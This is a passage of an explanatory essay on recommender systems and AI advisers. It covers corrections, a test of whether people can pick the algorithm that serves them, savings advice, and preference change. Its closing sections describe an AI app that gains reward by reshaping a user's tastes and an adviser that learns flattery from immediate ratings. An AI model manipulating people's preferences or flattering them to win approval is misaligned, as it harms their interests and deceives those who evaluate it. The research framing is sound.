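People's likes and reposts matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies correlated slightly negatively with their values. People often reply because they disagree. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply can count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may therefore learn to show people posts they want to argue with. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual behaviour include only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

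### Learning from corrections

When an agent chooses for people, they can correct its choice. If Nadia's agent is about to order a burger and she changes the order to a salad, the app learns that she preferred the salad to the burger.

*Jev-DLC* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries such corrections forward without retraining the underlying model. Part of it counts how often the person has picked each kind of option. The rest changes the scores just enough to put the corrected choice ahead by a set margin. Suppose the burger scores 1.0, the salad scores 0.5, and the person's correction is to choose the salad. If the margin is 1, the gap has to change by 1.5, so the system adds 0.75 to the salad and takes 0.75 from the burger.

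The scores of other dishes change according to how closely those dishes resemble these two. If a grain bowl has a similarity of 0.8 to the salad and 0.6 to the burger, its score rises by 0.75 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.15. A single correction can therefore help score dishes that Nadia has never ordered, but only if her reasons for it apply to those dishes too.

On a test built from an existing set of user histories, the unadjusted model predicted 39.4% of choices correctly. Giving it the person's last four interactions raised this to 42.4%, and the new system reached 44.8%. Once a user had given feedback at least twice, the new system's accuracy was 56.1%, 7.5 percentage points above the best alternative.

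This measures how well the system predicts the next choice, not whether the person endorses it. If Omar's agent orders gum one evening and he changes the order to cigarettes, the same update will rank cigarettes higher. The developer could count only the corrections he makes in the morning, but would then have to make the same decision about which of his choices to trust. Corrections help most when the agent has misunderstood the person, and much less when the person's own wishes conflict.

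### Whether people recognise an algorithm that serves them

Ekstrand and Willemsen propose letting people choose which algorithm makes their recommendations. Omar could then pick one that favours gum. This protects people only if they can tell which algorithm serves them better.

Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with 284 people who chose between lotteries paying $0, $5 or $10. With lotteries, researchers can calculate how good each option is for a particular person. Participants first stated how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a 50% chance of $10, which showed how much they disliked risk. They then made ten choices from lists drawn up by one algorithm and ten from lists drawn up by another.

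One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant, and the other by that value minus the expected cost to the platform. Suppose a cautious participant is indifferent between a safe lottery with an average payout of $4.50 and a risky one that averages $5.50. The second algorithm would rank the safe lottery higher because it costs the platform a dollar less on average. Participants knew only that "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2" had made the lists.

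Participants picked the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the algorithm that served their interests and 21.3% of the time with the platform's algorithm. The platform's algorithm cost them about $0.70 in expected payout per choice, or $0.57 after accounting for their attitudes to risk. They spent almost the same time per choice with both algorithms, about 18 seconds, so they didn't seem to trust the better list enough to search it less carefully.

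Each participant then received $1, which they could keep or use to improve their odds of getting one of the algorithms for ten more choices. On average, they spent 14 cents to favour the better one. Only one of the ten choices could count towards the payout, so the better algorithm wasn't worth that price on payout alone. But the people who had gained most from it weren't willing to pay noticeably more. Together, participants' gains, the time they saved and the order of the algorithms explained only about 3% of the variation in what they would pay.

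This makes the higher hypothetical payments in Khambatta and colleagues' trial less reassuring, since willingness to pay for an algorithm may be a poor measure of how much it helps. It also casts doubt on whether letting people choose between algorithms protects them. Participants had very little information, though, and Schleef suggests testing whether explanations would help. The experiment also measured benefit by participants' attitudes to risk, which it assessed with a single question, and didn't ask whether they later endorsed their choices.

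### Advice on saving

Save More Tomorrow, the savings programme with the financial consultant, shows how far advice can depart from past behaviour. Ludwig and colleagues recount that 286 of the 315 employees approached took the consultation. Most of them agreed to save more, usually starting with their next pay rise.

The consultant's software usually recommended the largest contribution the plan allowed, but the consultant had found that the average worker, given that advice, "shuts down and does nothing". To give advice people would accept, the consultant first asked how much more they were willing to save, and limited the recommended increase to 5% unless they were willing to go further.

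Energy-saving advice can work the same way. Ekstrand and Willemsen describe a recommender that orders measures by difficulty, from switching off the lights to buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests those that match what the person can manage. It advises steps towards the person's goal and uses their past behaviour to help determine how difficult the next step should be. A record of past choices can therefore be useful even to a system that aims to change the person's behaviour.

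Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, the economists who designed Save More Tomorrow, reported in 2004 that people who joined its schedule of savings increases went from saving 3.5% of their pay to 13.6% over 40 months. Four out of five stayed in the plan through four pay rises. A model trained on their earlier contributions would have recommended saving about 3.5%.

These workers chose to join, so comparing them with those who didn't is not a fair test of the plan. Staying in it is also weak evidence of endorsement, because the plan relied on people's tendency to leave arrangements as they are. Ludwig and colleagues add that a worker might be funding the extra saving by building up credit card debt or visiting elderly parents less often. Still, over half of Americans aged 60 to 79 in one survey wished they had saved more when they were younger, so most people would probably later approve of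 the advice to save more.

Ludwig and colleagues think language models could give this kind of advice more cheaply and patiently. The models could also correct misunderstandings that look like preferences. In New York City, 47% of people who received a court summons for a low-level offence failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form to put the time and place near the top, the no-show rate fell by seven percentage points. A model trained on the old behaviour would have treated some of those people as unwilling to attend when they were only confused. Ludwig and colleagues had a language model explain the original form. It produced a much clearer version in seconds, but they didn't test whether this got more people to court.

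A proper trial of a language-model adviser would randomly assign people to use it, then ask them weeks or months later whether they regretted their decisions. Ratings collected during the conversation aren't a good substitute. In *PRISM-X*, people rated flattering answers higher, so an adviser trained on immediate approval might learn to praise Omar's plan to quit without helping him carry it out.

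### Advice that changes what people want

Later approval has its own weakness, because a system can earn it by changing the person.

Suppose the developer trains Nadia's app to maximise how highly she rates her lunches six months from now. She now rates soup 7 and burgers 5. If the app recommends soup, she will still rate it 7. If it shows her burgers every day, she will grow so fond of them that she rates them 9. The app scores higher by changing her taste than by satisfying it, and the developer will read her ratings as a success.

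In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues showed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. Judging everything by Nadia's present standards would stop the app from promoting burgers, but also from helping her acquire a taste. If she would rate a spicy stew 5 today and 9 after trying it ten times, her ratings would match those for the burger.

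Having the system plan less far ahead partly helps, since a system that maximises only today's rating gains nothing from slowly changing her taste. But it also has no reason to help with a goal that takes months, such as Omar's. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences can change. Each either allowed some unwanted influence or was so cautious that it ruled out useful help.

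A randomised trial can measure the app's influence. If customers who see burgers every day come to like them more than similar customers who don't, the app has changed their taste. The trial can't determine whether the change was good, but one way to decide is to ask people beforehand. Workers in Save More Tomorrow agreed in advance to each increase in their savings contributions. Similarly, before the app starts recommending the stew, Nadia could agree to try it ten times. Her consent is less reassuring if the app has already spent months shaping what she is willing to try.
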